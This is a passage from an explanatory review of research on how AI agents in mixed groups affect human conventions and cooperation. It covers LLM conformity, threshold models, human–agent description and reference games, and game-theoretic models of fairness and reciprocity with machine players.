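When the lead is small, tanh(β*m*) is almost equal to β*m*, so each step multiplies the lead by about β. A small lead grows if β is above 1 and dies out if β is below 1, so agents with a β below 1 can't reach a consensus except by luck, however many steps they take.

A β above 1 produces a majority, but not necessarily full agreement. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent with β = 2 dissents about once in 56 choices. A group of 50 such agents has roughly one dissenter at a time and occasionally agrees completely, while a group of 1,000 averages at least 18 dissenters and practically never agrees completely. The expected number of dissenters falls below one when β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

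Larger groups need a higher β, but for most models β falls as the group grows. Each of these models therefore has a group size beyond which its agents stop reaching full agreement. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the required β at 1,000 agents, so they did not find its limit. The comparable limit for informal human groups is commonly estimated at around 200 people. All these models are now old, and the limit rose steeply with general ability, so current models can probably agree in much larger groups.

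Conformity can work for or against a committed minority. Suppose a group of crowd-followers has settled on one opinion, and a share *c* of its members are committed to the other. The lead of the new opinion then moves from *m* to *c* + (1 − *c*) tanh(β*m*), where a higher β means stronger conformity. The tipping point for *c* is about 16% when β is 2 and about 24% when β is 3. Strong conformists are harder to move because they follow the old majority so closely, but once the balance has shifted, they complete the change faster and more thoroughly than weak conformists do. Adding crowd-following agents to a group may therefore keep its customs stable for longer but make any eventual change more abrupt.

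Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, found that simple rules like this formula reproduce a simulated society well when every agent reacts to the whole group, but not when agents see only their neighbours. A β measured by showing an agent the complete list of opinions is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it reads only its own team's messages.

### When the majority is wrong

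De Marzo and colleagues chose questions with no right answer, where conformity is fairly harmless, but models also conform when more is at stake. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports on two follow-up studies. Models that did very well alone on a simple visual test gave wrong answers under peer pressure, much as people did in psychology experiments seventy years ago. Models also adopted unsafe values from a majority. Zhu and colleagues' experiment on wrong answers had similar results.

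The content of a claim still matters. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how likely an agent is to adopt a claim given how many of its peers endorse it. The curve was S-shaped: a few endorsements had little effect, but with more, the probability rose quickly. The number needed for that rise depended on the claim's plausibility, the source's reliability and the agent's disposition, so a plausible falsehood needs fewer endorsements than an absurd one. A consensus was also far harder to remove than to establish. If people show the same pattern, withdrawing the agents that started a change may not undo it.

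### Why one agent can be enough

The S-shaped curve suggests another way to count. In the threshold model, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, every member has an adoption threshold, the number of others who must already show a behaviour before that member takes it up. Consider ten colleagues with the thresholds

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9.

The colleague with threshold 0 starts labelling AI-written text unprompted. The next two each need to see two others doing it, but only one is, so labelling stops there. If an AI agent with threshold 1 replaces one of the colleagues with threshold 2, the agent joins the first colleague. Two are now labelling, which is enough for the remaining colleague with threshold 2. That makes three, which is enough for the colleague with threshold 3, and so on until all ten label their text. The agent was only slightly easier to persuade than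 the person it replaced, and was not committed to any behaviour.

More agents would not necessarily have a greater effect. If agents with a threshold of 2 instead replaced the five colleagues with the *highest* thresholds, half the group would be much easier to persuade than the people they replaced. The group's average threshold would fall from 4.6 to 2.1, but labelling would still stop at one person because nobody has a threshold between 0 and 2. The average can therefore be almost useless for a forecast, and it's worth finding out who would move second.

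Experiments with people give this reasoning some support. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) tested a threshold model in a large laboratory study. Participants' preferences gradually moved away from the established norm, so they had to weigh the gain from breaking it against the pressure to conform. The results showed that measurable features of a group can predict where its tipping point lies.

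Hitz, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, tested whether AI agents have lower thresholds than people by repeating choice experiments with language models in place of the human participants. The models tended to have lower thresholds. The researchers then simulated the spread of a behaviour in two settings, and in both it spread faster and further when some members were artificial.

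A choice experiment can reveal a threshold because it varies how many others have adopted a behaviour and records when participants follow. Suppose that adopting is worth *a* + *bk* to an agent when *k* of its contacts have adopted, and that not adopting is worth nothing. The threshold is then −*a*/*b*, which is three contacts if *a* = −3 and *b* = 1. It falls to one and a half if *b* doubles, so that the agent cares more about what others do, or if *a* rises to −1.5, so that the agent likes the behaviour itself more. Two agents who differed in this way would adopt at the same point but respond differently to later changes. Each contact who dropped the behaviour would reduce its value to the first agent by twice as much as to the second. If the behaviour changed to something less attractive, the second agent would lose its reason for adopting early, while the first would still be easily influenced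 by its contacts.

The main weakness of this evidence is that people and AI models never interacted. Hitz and colleagues measured the two groups' thresholds separately and combined them in a simulation, which assumes that people react to an agent adopting a behaviour as they would to a person adopting it. The direction of the result is plausible, since lowering some members' thresholds can only help a behaviour spread in the basic threshold model. How much faster a real network would change is much less certain.

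### Making an estimate for a real group

None of these experiments put people and language models together in a live group, so any figure for a mixed population is partly an extrapolation. It is usually best to start with the experiments on whichever group is the majority. In an office of 80 people and 20 agents, a custom can't change unless people switch, so the human experiment is more relevant than the all-AI ones. In a system of 80 agents and 20 people, the all-AI experiments are more relevant, but their results range from 2% to 67%, so it is probably better to test the actual model than to use a figure from another model.

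It is often better to measure the agents' share by encounters than by head count, because people in the naming game respond to the names they hear. Five agents among 95 people are 5% of the group. If each agent takes part in six times as many exchanges as a person, the agents account for 30 of every 125 turns, or 24%, which is close to the tipping point in Centola and colleagues' model. Agents that draft replies for everyone or post to every channel could easily be this active. They can also make a behaviour look more popular than it is.

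People may give an agent's behaviour less weight than a colleague's. If they give each agent half the weight of a person, agents must make up 40% of a group, rather than 25%, to have a quarter of the influence. This discounting should matter more for a social norm, where people also care about approval, than for a pure convention, where they benefit as much from matching an agent as from matching a person.

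Attachment to the old behaviour can also raise the number of agents needed. Participants in the experiments did not care which name a face was given. Centola and colleagues found that a moderate preference for the old convention raised the tipping point only a little in their model, but people are much more attached to some customs. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, describe how footbinding persisted in China. The government tried to abolish it from 1665, yet most women in northern rural counties still underwent it at the start of the twentieth century, since families saw unbound women as less desirable brides. Once women in northern and central China began to abandon the practice in the 1910s, it disappeared within about 30 years. By contrast, Ashery and colleagues cite observations of minorities as small as 0.3%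 setting off large changes in language and society.

With a range this wide, an organisation that can run a trial should do so. The company with 40 teams gave every team four agents, so it learned what happens at only one share. It could instead give ten teams one agent each, ten teams two, ten teams three and ten teams four. With eight people in a team, the agents' shares would be 11%, 20%, 27% and 33%, which fall on both sides of the human tipping point. The company should run the trial for as long as its forecast is meant to cover, then count how many people, excluding agents, label their text. Small teams will vary a lot by chance, so ten of each kind would give only a rough range for the tipping point.

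## Testing what happens when people and AI agents form a convention together

The estimates so far combine experiments on people with separate experiments on machines. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put people and language models in the same live groups and varied the share of agents. The groups had no existing convention, so the experiment tested whether they would settle on one and whose it would be.

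### The description game

Each group had 24 members and played 40 rounds, which all went like this:

1. The software paired members at random, with new pairs every time.
2. Both partners saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. Each wrote one English sentence describing it, without seeing the other's.
3. Each then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The score decided their pay for the round.

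Chen and colleagues had everyone describe the same tangram throughout, and picked one that people could see as several things, such as an animal or a person. They took the random pairing from *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions* (Centola and Baronchelli, 2015). People in that experiment named a face, which leaves much less room to differ than writing sentences does. Every group of 24 in which anyone could be paired with anyone was using a single name by round 22.

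The people were students in China who had passed a short test of written English. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can interpret images. Their prompt contained the rules and an instruction to maximise their points.

A small language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Two sentences get a similarity score of 1 if their lists point in the same direction and about 0 if the sentences are unrelated. A group's agreement is the average score over all 276 pairs of members in the last round. Chen and colleagues also adjust each member's score for that member's average over the game. These adjustments cancel out across the group, so they can affect the error bars but not the result.

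### Agreement at each share of agents

The fourth column of the table shows the agreement that each group reached. The last column is hypothetical.

| Agents' share | People | Agents | Agreement | Agreement if people and agents ignored each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

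Agreement was 8% stronger in the group with three agents than in the group made up only of people. It was 23% weaker with eight agents and 14.5% weaker with twelve, but strong again with 18.

Chen and colleagues measured how far each member had moved towards the sentences the other side wrote in round one, to see who had adapted to whom. In the group with three agents, the agents moved further than the people, though with so few agents this could be chance. In the other mixed groups, people moved significantly further than agents. So the group with three agents seems to have agreed on a convention closer to the people's first sentences, and the group with 18 on one closer to the agents'.

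The dip and recovery alone are weaker evidence of influence than they look. The last column of the table also dips and recovers, but it assumes that people converged only with people and agents only with agents. It uses invented similarities of 0.70 between two people's sentences, 0.85 between two agents' and 0.45 between a person's and an agent's. At 50% agents, just over half of all possible pairs consist of a person and an agent, who agree least. At 75%, more than half consist of two agents. Separate averages for the three kinds of pair would show how much of the recovery came from people. But the invented figures can't explain why agreement rose at 12.5% or why people moved towards the agents.

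### What the groups agreed on

The groups with three and 18 agents reached similar levels of agreement, but on very different descriptions. Typical words were "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with 18. Chen and colleagues had a larger language model rate the descriptions from the last five rounds on a scale from 0 to 1. The descriptions from the group with three agents had higher average ratings for comparing the figure to something in the real world (0.80, versus 0.05 with 18 agents), treating the figure as a whole (0.69 versus 0.35) and describing an action (0.39 versus 0). Ratings from two other models showed the same pattern.

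Agents wrote three-quarters of the descriptions in the second group, so part of this difference comes from how agents usually write. But the people must have changed too, because even if every agent had scored zero for real-world comparisons, an overall average of 0.05 means that the six people averaged at most 0.20. Chen and colleagues argue that geometric descriptions are less efficient and harder for newcomers to pick up, although they did not test this by adding newcomers.

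Chen and colleagues also traced where the lasting words came from. For each word that appeared in all of the last five rounds, they counted who used it in the three rounds after it first appeared, and adjusted for the number of people and agents. The resulting score is 0.5 if people and agents contributed equally per head, and 1 if only agents contributed. When a third of the group were agents, the average score was 0.607, which means that each agent used the lasting words early on about one and a half times as often as each person did. Chen and colleagues describe this as agents contributing 60.7% of the final words, but that description ignores the adjustment for the number of people and agents.

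For ideas, they sorted sentences that mentioned similar objects, properties and relations into sets, and scored each set in the same way. In the same group of people and agents, the agents' score for ideas was only about 0.36. Their score for words could be higher because a sentence such as "a rabbit made of triangles" uses an agent's word to express a person's idea. When agents made up half the group, their score for ideas overtook their score for words, and at 75% it reached 1. Agents that share a vocabulary can easily add a word to the group's descriptions, but it seems to take many more of them to change what people see in the figure.

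### Why people moved further than the agents

Before any contact, the agents' descriptions were already far more similar to one another than the people's were, because all the agents ran on the same model. To choose a tangram, Chen and colleagues had asked this model for ten separate descriptions of each candidate. For the shortlisted tangrams, the average similarity between descriptions was 0.65 to 0.70, about what 24 people reached after 40 rounds of trying to agree.

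The agents also changed less. Chen and colleagues call it *adoption* when a member's sentence moves closer to a partner's, and *persistence* when it stays close to the member's own previous sentence. People adopted more than agents in the first 20 rounds. Everyone became more persistent in the last 20, people by 0.14 and agents by only 0.06. These two facts could explain the agents' pull. A person who met several agents in a row kept seeing much the same description, whereas a person who met several people saw a different one each time, so moving towards the agents was the easier way to earn points.

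People were less willing to adopt a partner's sentence when they thought the partner was an AI. After the game, each person reviewed nine exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an AI, and rated their willingness to adopt the partner's sentence from 1 to 5. Believing the partner was an AI lowered the rating by 0.46 points, other things being equal. But people were more willing to adopt a sentence that was close to the group's average, and in a group with 18 agents, the agents largely determine that average. In that group, the reluctance disappeared and even reversed. Its six people also agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did, so they apparently conformed to wording they did not much like.

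This part of the explanation is less certain. People made these judgements afterwards, and some may have decided that a sentence came from an AI *because* they disliked it. Chen and colleagues' measure of the pressure to conform was higher with 18 agents than with three, but with only six people in the 18-agent condition, the difference was not statistically significant.

### More stubborn agents and a weaker model

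Chen and colleagues then kept the agents' share at a third and changed the agents themselves. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the agents scored higher for ideas than for words.

| The eight agents | Agreement | Ratio of ideas to words |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| told to imitate their partners | no significant change | 0.34 |
| told to keep their own wording | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| running on a smaller model | 0.73 | 0.46 |

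The stubborn agents had more influence over the group's ideas, but the group agreed less. These agents made up a third of the group, more than the tipping point in Centola and colleagues' naming experiment, but still did not unite it. One difference is that the planted members in the naming experiment all used the same name from the start, while the stubborn agents each kept their own wording. The imitating agents lost influence over ideas without making the group agree significantly more.

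The smaller model made the largest difference to agreement. The group with eight of these weaker agents agreed slightly more than the all-human group. Chen and colleagues think the smaller model's descriptions varied too much from round to round to pull people in any direction. If so, the share of agents needed to disrupt a group depends heavily on the model, and a figure such as 33% is hard to interpret without knowing which model was used.

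### When one person has one AI partner

Pairs of one person and one AI did much worse in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026). Each pair was two people, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5, or one of each, and stayed together for 50 rounds. Both partners saw the same ten tangrams. One described a marked tangram and the other tried to pick it out, and then they swapped roles. Each tangram came up five times, so a pair could develop a shared name for it.

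| Pair | Correct at the start | Correct at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| two AIs | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| one person, one AI | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

Pairs of people and pairs of AIs both formed conventions, but of different kinds. Between people, 68% of descriptions were mainly analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with only 5% between AIs, where most of the rest were wholly or partly geometric. Chen and colleagues found the same contrast with a different model. In the mixed pairs, people often proposed short names that GPT-5 did not take up. Other describers reused more of a description's words after it succeeded than after it failed, but GPT-5 showed no significant sign of doing this when its partner was a person.

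Jones and colleagues then tested whether the problem was only one of style. They prompted GPT-5 to use analogies, to be very brief, and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. Messages became as short as those between people, and 59% of its partners took it for a person, up from 12% with the ordinary prompt. But accuracy improved only a little, and pairs of people were still far more accurate and reused more of each other's words. Two copies of GPT-5 with the new prompt did very well together. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of interpreting the figures before they can build a convention, so the ability to form one may depend on the pair rather than on either partner alone.

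Pairs of a person and an AI also failed in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), where partners could chat freely about pictures of baskets. When GPT-5.2 gave the descriptions, accuracy started at 85% and fell steeply over four rounds. When the person gave them, accuracy started lower and did not improve. In a small follow-up, pairs of GPT-5.2 and another company's model generally did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy had fallen to 50% by the last round. The researchers ran each combination at most twice, but the result suggests that AIs coordinate well with copies of themselves but not with AIs in general.

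People and AI agents can communicate in a made-up language if they first learn the same words. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people and Meta's Llama 3 learned the same 15 made-up words, such as "watopo", for sets of coloured shapes. They then used and changed these words while playing a guessing game. Mixed pairs guessed correctly 66% of the time, compared with 80% for pairs of people and 25% for random guessing. The mixed pairs' final words were more like those of human pairs than those of AI pairs. The pictures differed only in shape, colour and number, so the partners had little room to see them differently.

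Conventions also matter in the card game Hanabi, where they allow the hints players give each other to mean more than they literally say. *The Convention Gap* (2026) compared how often played cards should have failed, based on the literal information alone, with how often they did fail. The gap was 26 percentage points when two people played together, 16 when people played with AI partners, and about zero when AIs played together. People seem to use their conventions with AI partners too, but benefit less from them.

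### Reconciling the groups with the pairs

The two main results conflict less than they seem to. A pair of one person and one AI is a very small group that is half agents, and Chen and colleagues' group with 50% agents also agreed less than people did without agents. It is still unclear why people came to use the agents' descriptions in the group with 75% agents.

Group pressure is a likely reason. In a pair, nobody else backs up either partner's wording, but in a group, several members may independently come up with the same wording. In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) had pairs and larger groups of people invent labels for ambiguous shapes. Two pairs shared 6% of their labels on average, while two groups of 50 shared half. Labels that many people thought of, such as "crab", often failed in pairs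 but spread in large groups because enough members suggested them independently. Popularity mattered more than how well the label fitted. When the researchers planted members who all used the rare label "sumo" and made up 37% of the group, "sumo" beat "crab" in all six groups. In a group with 18 copies of one model, "triangle" has the same advantage that "crab" had.

People also adopt an AI's wording when no group is present, at least when the wording is useful. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 40 people each solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. The model introduced identifiers for the pieces, such as "ID16", and people often started using them, so group pressure probably strengthens a tendency people already have. The model, however, kept repeating phrases like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" long after "the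 checkerboard" would have been enough.

The task may matter just as much. Chen and colleagues paid people for writing similar sentences, whether or not the sentences identified anything. "An asymmetrical shape made of triangles and a square" would closely match an agent's sentence, but it would also fit many tangrams, since they all use the same seven pieces. Jones and colleagues' players had to tell ten tangrams apart, so that description would have failed. The strong agreement with 18 agents therefore doesn't show that people and agents could communicate well. Chen and colleagues also used the same similarity model to pay people and to measure the outcome, so some players may just have learned which sentences scored well.

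The experiments also used different models, so nobody can yet say which difference was decisive. Researchers could test this by running Jones and colleagues' picking game in groups of 24, using the same model throughout and varying only the agents' share. If people adopted the agents' names when agents made up 75% of the group but not in pairs, group pressure would be the better explanation. If mixed groups kept picking the wrong tangram at every share, the task would be the better explanation.

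### Designing a better experiment

A repeat of Chen and colleagues' experiment would need more groups. The 127 people they recruited are exactly enough for one group in each of their eight conditions. Their significance tests compare the members of one group with those of another, but people who have influenced each other for 40 rounds are not independent observations. If agreement varied between otherwise identical groups with a standard deviation of 0.08, the difference between two single groups would have a standard deviation of 0.11, so the drop of 0.16 at 33.3% could easily be luck. With ten groups at each share, the standard error of the difference would be under 0.04, and a drop of 0.16 would be convincing. Guilbeault and colleagues ran 15 groups of each size.

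In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) passed statements about whether red meat causes disease around a network of 25 positions. People or agents running on xAI's Grok picked the statement that their neighbours would most likely agree with, and then reworded it. Opinions ended up least polarised when half the participants were agents, with a score of 0.20, compared with 0.45 for people alone. However, Gaubert and colleagues ran each of these two networks only once, and they say that repeated runs are needed. They ran the agents-only network 21 times, and its results imply a standard deviation of about 0.3 between runs, which is larger than the 0.25 difference between the other two networks. That difference could therefore be due to chance, so it is only weak evidence against the disruption that Chen and colleagues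 found at 50%.

Experimenters should also vary the model and the prompt. All of Chen and colleagues' agents came from one family of models, and newer models may behave differently. Real groups may also contain agents from several companies, whose starting points would differ more and so might influence people less. Prompts can have a large effect, as Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) found with pairs of AIs in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*. When they asked GPT-5.5 to be informative but concise, it kept giving long descriptions of baskets. When they explicitly told it to shorten them, it went from about five words per basket to fewer than three and still got 97.5% right. The two prompts also differed in other ways, but a result from one prompt may not hold for another.

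The researchers told people different things about their partners. Chen and colleagues said that any partner might be an AI, but not which ones were. Jones and colleagues referred only to a "partner". Kouwenhoven and colleagues told everyone that they were playing with a person, and nine of the 15 people with an AI partner believed it. If people are reluctant to adopt wording they think is an AI's, these differences could affect how much they adapt. A cleaner test would show people the same sentences, randomly labelled as written by a person or an AI.

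A description game, like the naming game, tests conventions rather than norms. Anagnou and Salge point out that paying players to match is already known to produce conventions, and in Chen and colleagues' game no one could reprimand a partner for an odd description. To study a norm, an experimenter could let players spend some of their earnings to fine a partner for an unusual description, and ask players what they think others approve of. If the experimenter then stopped paying for similarity, players who had only wanted the money could go back to describing rabbits, while those who expected disapproval would have a reason to keep writing about triangles.

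## Testing whether cooperation norms hold when some partners are machines

The description game tested a convention, which players follow because they do better when they match. A norm of cooperation requires people to give something up, such as time to help a stranger or money for a common fund. Researchers have studied how machines affect such norms with mathematical models, which can follow a population until its behavior settles, and with experiments in which people play for small sums. The models mostly predict that a few well-designed machines will help cooperation, but the experimental results are more mixed.

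### How strategies spread by imitation

The models come from evolutionary game theory, which ignores what people think and tracks what they do and earn. Each player has a strategy, such as "always help" or "never help". From time to time, one player compares earnings with another and may copy the other's strategy. If player A earns π_A and player B earns π_B, a common rule is that A copies B with probability

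1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_B − π_A))).

Here β measures how strongly a difference in earnings affects whether one player copies another. Suppose B earns 0.4 more than A. A then copies B 51% of the time if β is 0.1, 60% if β is 1, and 98% if β is 10. Players also occasionally switch strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

Like the committed members in the naming game, a machine in such a model never copies anyone. It changes what each strategy earns because people now have to interact with it, and in some models people can also copy it. The players in these models have no expectations, so the models can show whether cooperative behaviour would last but not whether anyone would think it right.

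### Offering fair shares or refusing unfair ones

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse low offers even though a small share is better than nothing. This refusal is a sanction that costs the receiver a little and the proposer a lot.

Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, modelled 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers who never swap roles, like employers who make offers and applicants who answer them. Proposers offer either 50% or 10% of the sum, and receivers either insist on 50% or accept 10%. They then added generous machines, which always offer 50%, or strict machines, which refuse less than 50%.

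The strict machines did far more for fairness, and the payoffs show why. If the sum is 1, a fair offer always earns the proposer 0.5. When all the human receivers accept 10%, a low offer earns 0.9 from each of them and nothing from the machines. With *M* strict machines, a low offer therefore earns on average

0.9 × 100 / (100 + *M*).

A low offer earns 0.9 without machines, 0.75 with 20 strict machines and 0.6 with 50, so each strict machine makes low offers less profitable. A generous machine doesn't have this effect because human proposers never deal with it, and their low offers still earn 0.9. Receivers who meet it get 0.5 whether they are strict or not, so they gain nothing by becoming strict. A generous machine can influence people only by example, and people who follow earnings closely do not copy a player who earns less.

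Once the human proposers make fair offers, a strict receiver loses nothing, because there are no low offers left to reject. Human receivers then drift between the two strategies. Some copy the strict machines, which never change, so the human receivers eventually become strict too.

When β is 0.1, a single strict machine is enough to make both groups of people fair. But people with such a low β copy each other almost at random, so this happens more because the machine never changes its behavior than because of its sanctions. When β is 100 and people almost always copy the higher earner, generous machines have no effect, and Song and colleagues calculate that 58 strict ones are needed. That figure is hard to reconcile with the formula above, which implies that low offers remain more profitable until there are 80 strict machines, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than the number.

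They also tested a machine proposer that predicts the least each receiver will accept and offers exactly that. When people followed earnings closely, about eight such machines were enough by their calculation, although the payoffs again suggest around 25. These machines promote fairness by rewarding strict receivers, who get 50% from them, while lenient receivers get 10%. To do this, they need to predict every receiver perfectly.

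The advantage of strict machines also depends on the assumption that human proposers make the same offer to everyone. A proposer who could recognise the machines would do best to offer them 50% and everyone else 10%, so the machines would not raise anyone else's offers.

### Keeping track of who deserves help

A refusal punishes a proposer immediately. In larger groups, people can also rely on reputation. They help those who have helped others, and the reward for helping comes later from someone else. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity.

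In *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2024), one player can give up some payoff to give another player a larger benefit. Players always help, never help, or help only people in good standing. Pires and Santos compared four norms. Under all four, it is good to help a person in good standing and bad to refuse one, but the norms differ on which actions toward someone in bad standing count as good.

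| Norm | Helping someone in bad standing | Refusing someone in bad standing |
|---|---|---|
| Image Score | good | bad |
| Simple Standing | good | good |
| Shunning | bad | bad |
| Stern Judging | bad | good |

When the benefit of helping was only twice its cost, a population of 100 simulated people hardly cooperated. Replacing about five of them with machines that helped only those in good standing was enough to make cooperation almost universal under the norms Simple Standing and Stern Judging. When the benefit was 1.1 times the cost, it took about 15 machines.

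Machines that helped everyone left people's behaviour largely unchanged. They rewarded people who refused to help as much as people who helped, so a good reputation brought no extra benefit. Machines that never helped were worse, and even a few of them destroyed any existing cooperation.

This model assumes that everyone has the same opinion of everyone else. In real groups, people disagree, and then punishment can backfire. Suppose Ana thinks Ben is selfish and refuses to help him. Cleo thinks Ben is decent, so she thinks less of Ana for refusing. Dan, who agrees with Ana about Ben, now disagrees with Cleo about Ana. As such disagreements multiply, reputations stop showing who cooperates.

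Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave each simulated person private opinions and added an agent that everyone met in some of their interactions. The agent helped only people it considered good. Under the norms Image Score and Simple Standing, even occasional meetings with the agent raised cooperation. Under Shunning and Stern Judging, cooperation changed little until the meetings became frequent, and then almost everyone cooperated.

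The agent deals directly with so many people that it can tell who refuses to help. It withholds its own help from those people, which reduces the benefit of refusing. The agent can also lead people to agree more about each other, because if everyone thinks well of it, everyone will think badly of a person who refuses to help it. Agreement did increase under Simple Standing and Stern Judging. Under Shunning it fell, because at first people had agreed that almost everyone was bad, but cooperation still rose. More agreement is therefore not a reliable sign that a norm is working better.

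The gain in agreement depends on how people judge the agent. In the main version of the model, they consider only whether it helped, and ignore whether the person it refused deserved help. When Pires and Santos had people judge the agent the same way they judge each other, agreement under Stern Judging did not improve. The model also assumes that all copies of the agent share one set of opinions, which is plausible for a single company's product but not for a mixture of products. Nobody in the model copies the agent, so the results do not depend on people imitating machines.

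If the agent is common enough, people stop keeping track of reputations and help everyone, leaving the agent to refuse help to those who don't deserve it. Such a group would look very cooperative but would have little defence against selfish members if someone removed the agent.

### Why more bots can mean less cooperation

In the models so far, anyone can meet anyone. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) studies bots on a network in which people deal only with their neighbours. The idea of steering a network with bots goes back to experiments with people. The randomly acting bots that Han and colleagues cite come from a 2017 experiment by Shirado and Christakis, in which groups had to choose colours so that no two neighbours matched. Nobody gains by letting the others down in this task, so it does not test whether bots can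 sustain cooperation that requires people to give something up. Later experiments used bots that recommended making or breaking ties with other players.

Fu and colleagues' model does include such a cost. Reciprocating bots help cooperators and give nothing to those who don't cooperate, while neutral bots give nothing to anyone. In the paper's main example, each member of a network of 800 has four neighbours, and a helper gives up about 29% of what the recipient gains. Putting these values into the paper's formula gives the following long-run shares of people who cooperate.

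| Bots' share of the network | With reciprocating bots | With neutral bots |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42% | 42% |
| 20% | 69% | 51% |
| 40% | 78% | 55% |
| 60% | 73% | 55% |
| 80% | 61% | 53% |

Even neutral bots help cooperation, because they separate cooperators from people who would exploit them. But too many bots of either kind harm it. When bots make up 80% of the network, a person with four neighbours has on average fewer than one human neighbour, so cooperators can no longer support each other and people have hardly anyone to learn cooperation from.

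The formula is only approximate, especially when bots outnumber people. It assumes that earnings only weakly influence people's behavior and, in the main version, that people cannot copy the bots. The exact optimum is unlikely to carry over to a real group, but the reason for it might, since any norm that people learn from each other requires enough contact between them.

### One machine in a public goods game

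In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested real people with a public goods game. Each of four players gets 100 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.5 and divide it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. The table shows what happens if every player contributes either everything or nothing.

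| Players who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 | |
| 3 | 112.5 | 212.5 |
| 2 | 75 | 175 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 137.5 |
| 0 | | 100 |

Players get back only 0.375 tokens for each token they contribute, so the game is a four-player prisoner's dilemma. In experiments, many people cooperate conditionally, contributing as long as others do, and contributions usually decline over the rounds.

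In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, three players were people and the fourth was always a bot. One free-riding bot could make cooperating much less rewarding for the people. If all three contribute everything and the bot contributes nothing, they get 112.5 each and the bot gets the equivalent of 212.5. If one of them then stops contributing too, the remaining two get 75 each, less than if nobody had contributed.

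The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Some participants read that the fourth player was a human and others that it was an AI, but none were told how it would play. The three strategies and two descriptions made six conditions, and the final sample was 236 people. They played ten rounds, and after each round they saw the group's total and their own earnings, but not what each member had given.

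Mutzner and colleagues had predicted that people would contribute less alongside an AI, but the label made no detectable difference. In every condition, contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to about 30 to 40. People gave more if the others had given more in the previous round, and this response was about equally strong under both labels.

A study can fail to find a difference because it was too small, so Mutzner and colleagues also ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a difference larger than 5 tokens. This threshold is 5% of the endowment, but about an eighth of what people typically gave. The estimated effect of the AI label was −0.40 tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.75 to 2.95, so the result passed because the whole interval was within 5 tokens of zero.

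The bound is less secure than it looks. Mutzner and colleagues did not register this test in advance. Their analysis also treats group members as independent, as Chen and colleagues' tests do, although there were only about 80 groups. If contributions within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would rise from 2.03 to about 2.4 and the result would still pass the test, but with a correlation of 0.5 it would narrowly fail. Because the analysis holds the previous round's contributions constant, it measures the label's effect one round at a time. People partly repeat their previous contributions, with a weight of 0.28, so an effect of 3.75 tokens in every round would eventually build up to 3.75 / (1 − 0.28), or 5.2 tokens. A large effect is still very unlikely, but a true limit of 6 or 7 tokens would not be surprising.

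The experiment also measured people's expectations, which makes it more informative about norms than most. The typical participant guessed that the others had contributed 40.8 tokens (the actual figure was 41.0) and thought people were expected to contribute 45.6. In the Krupka-Weber task, people rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Neither these answers nor people's choices in a later one-off prisoner's dilemma differed noticeably between the labels.

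### Why the result applies to anonymous totals

People also contributed about as much with a bot that gave nothing as with one that gave everything, even though the bot's choice had a large effect on the total. If the three people give 40 tokens each, the total is 120 with the first bot and 220 with the second. If people hardly react to how much the fourth player gives, it is not surprising that they hardly react to whether it is a person or a machine.

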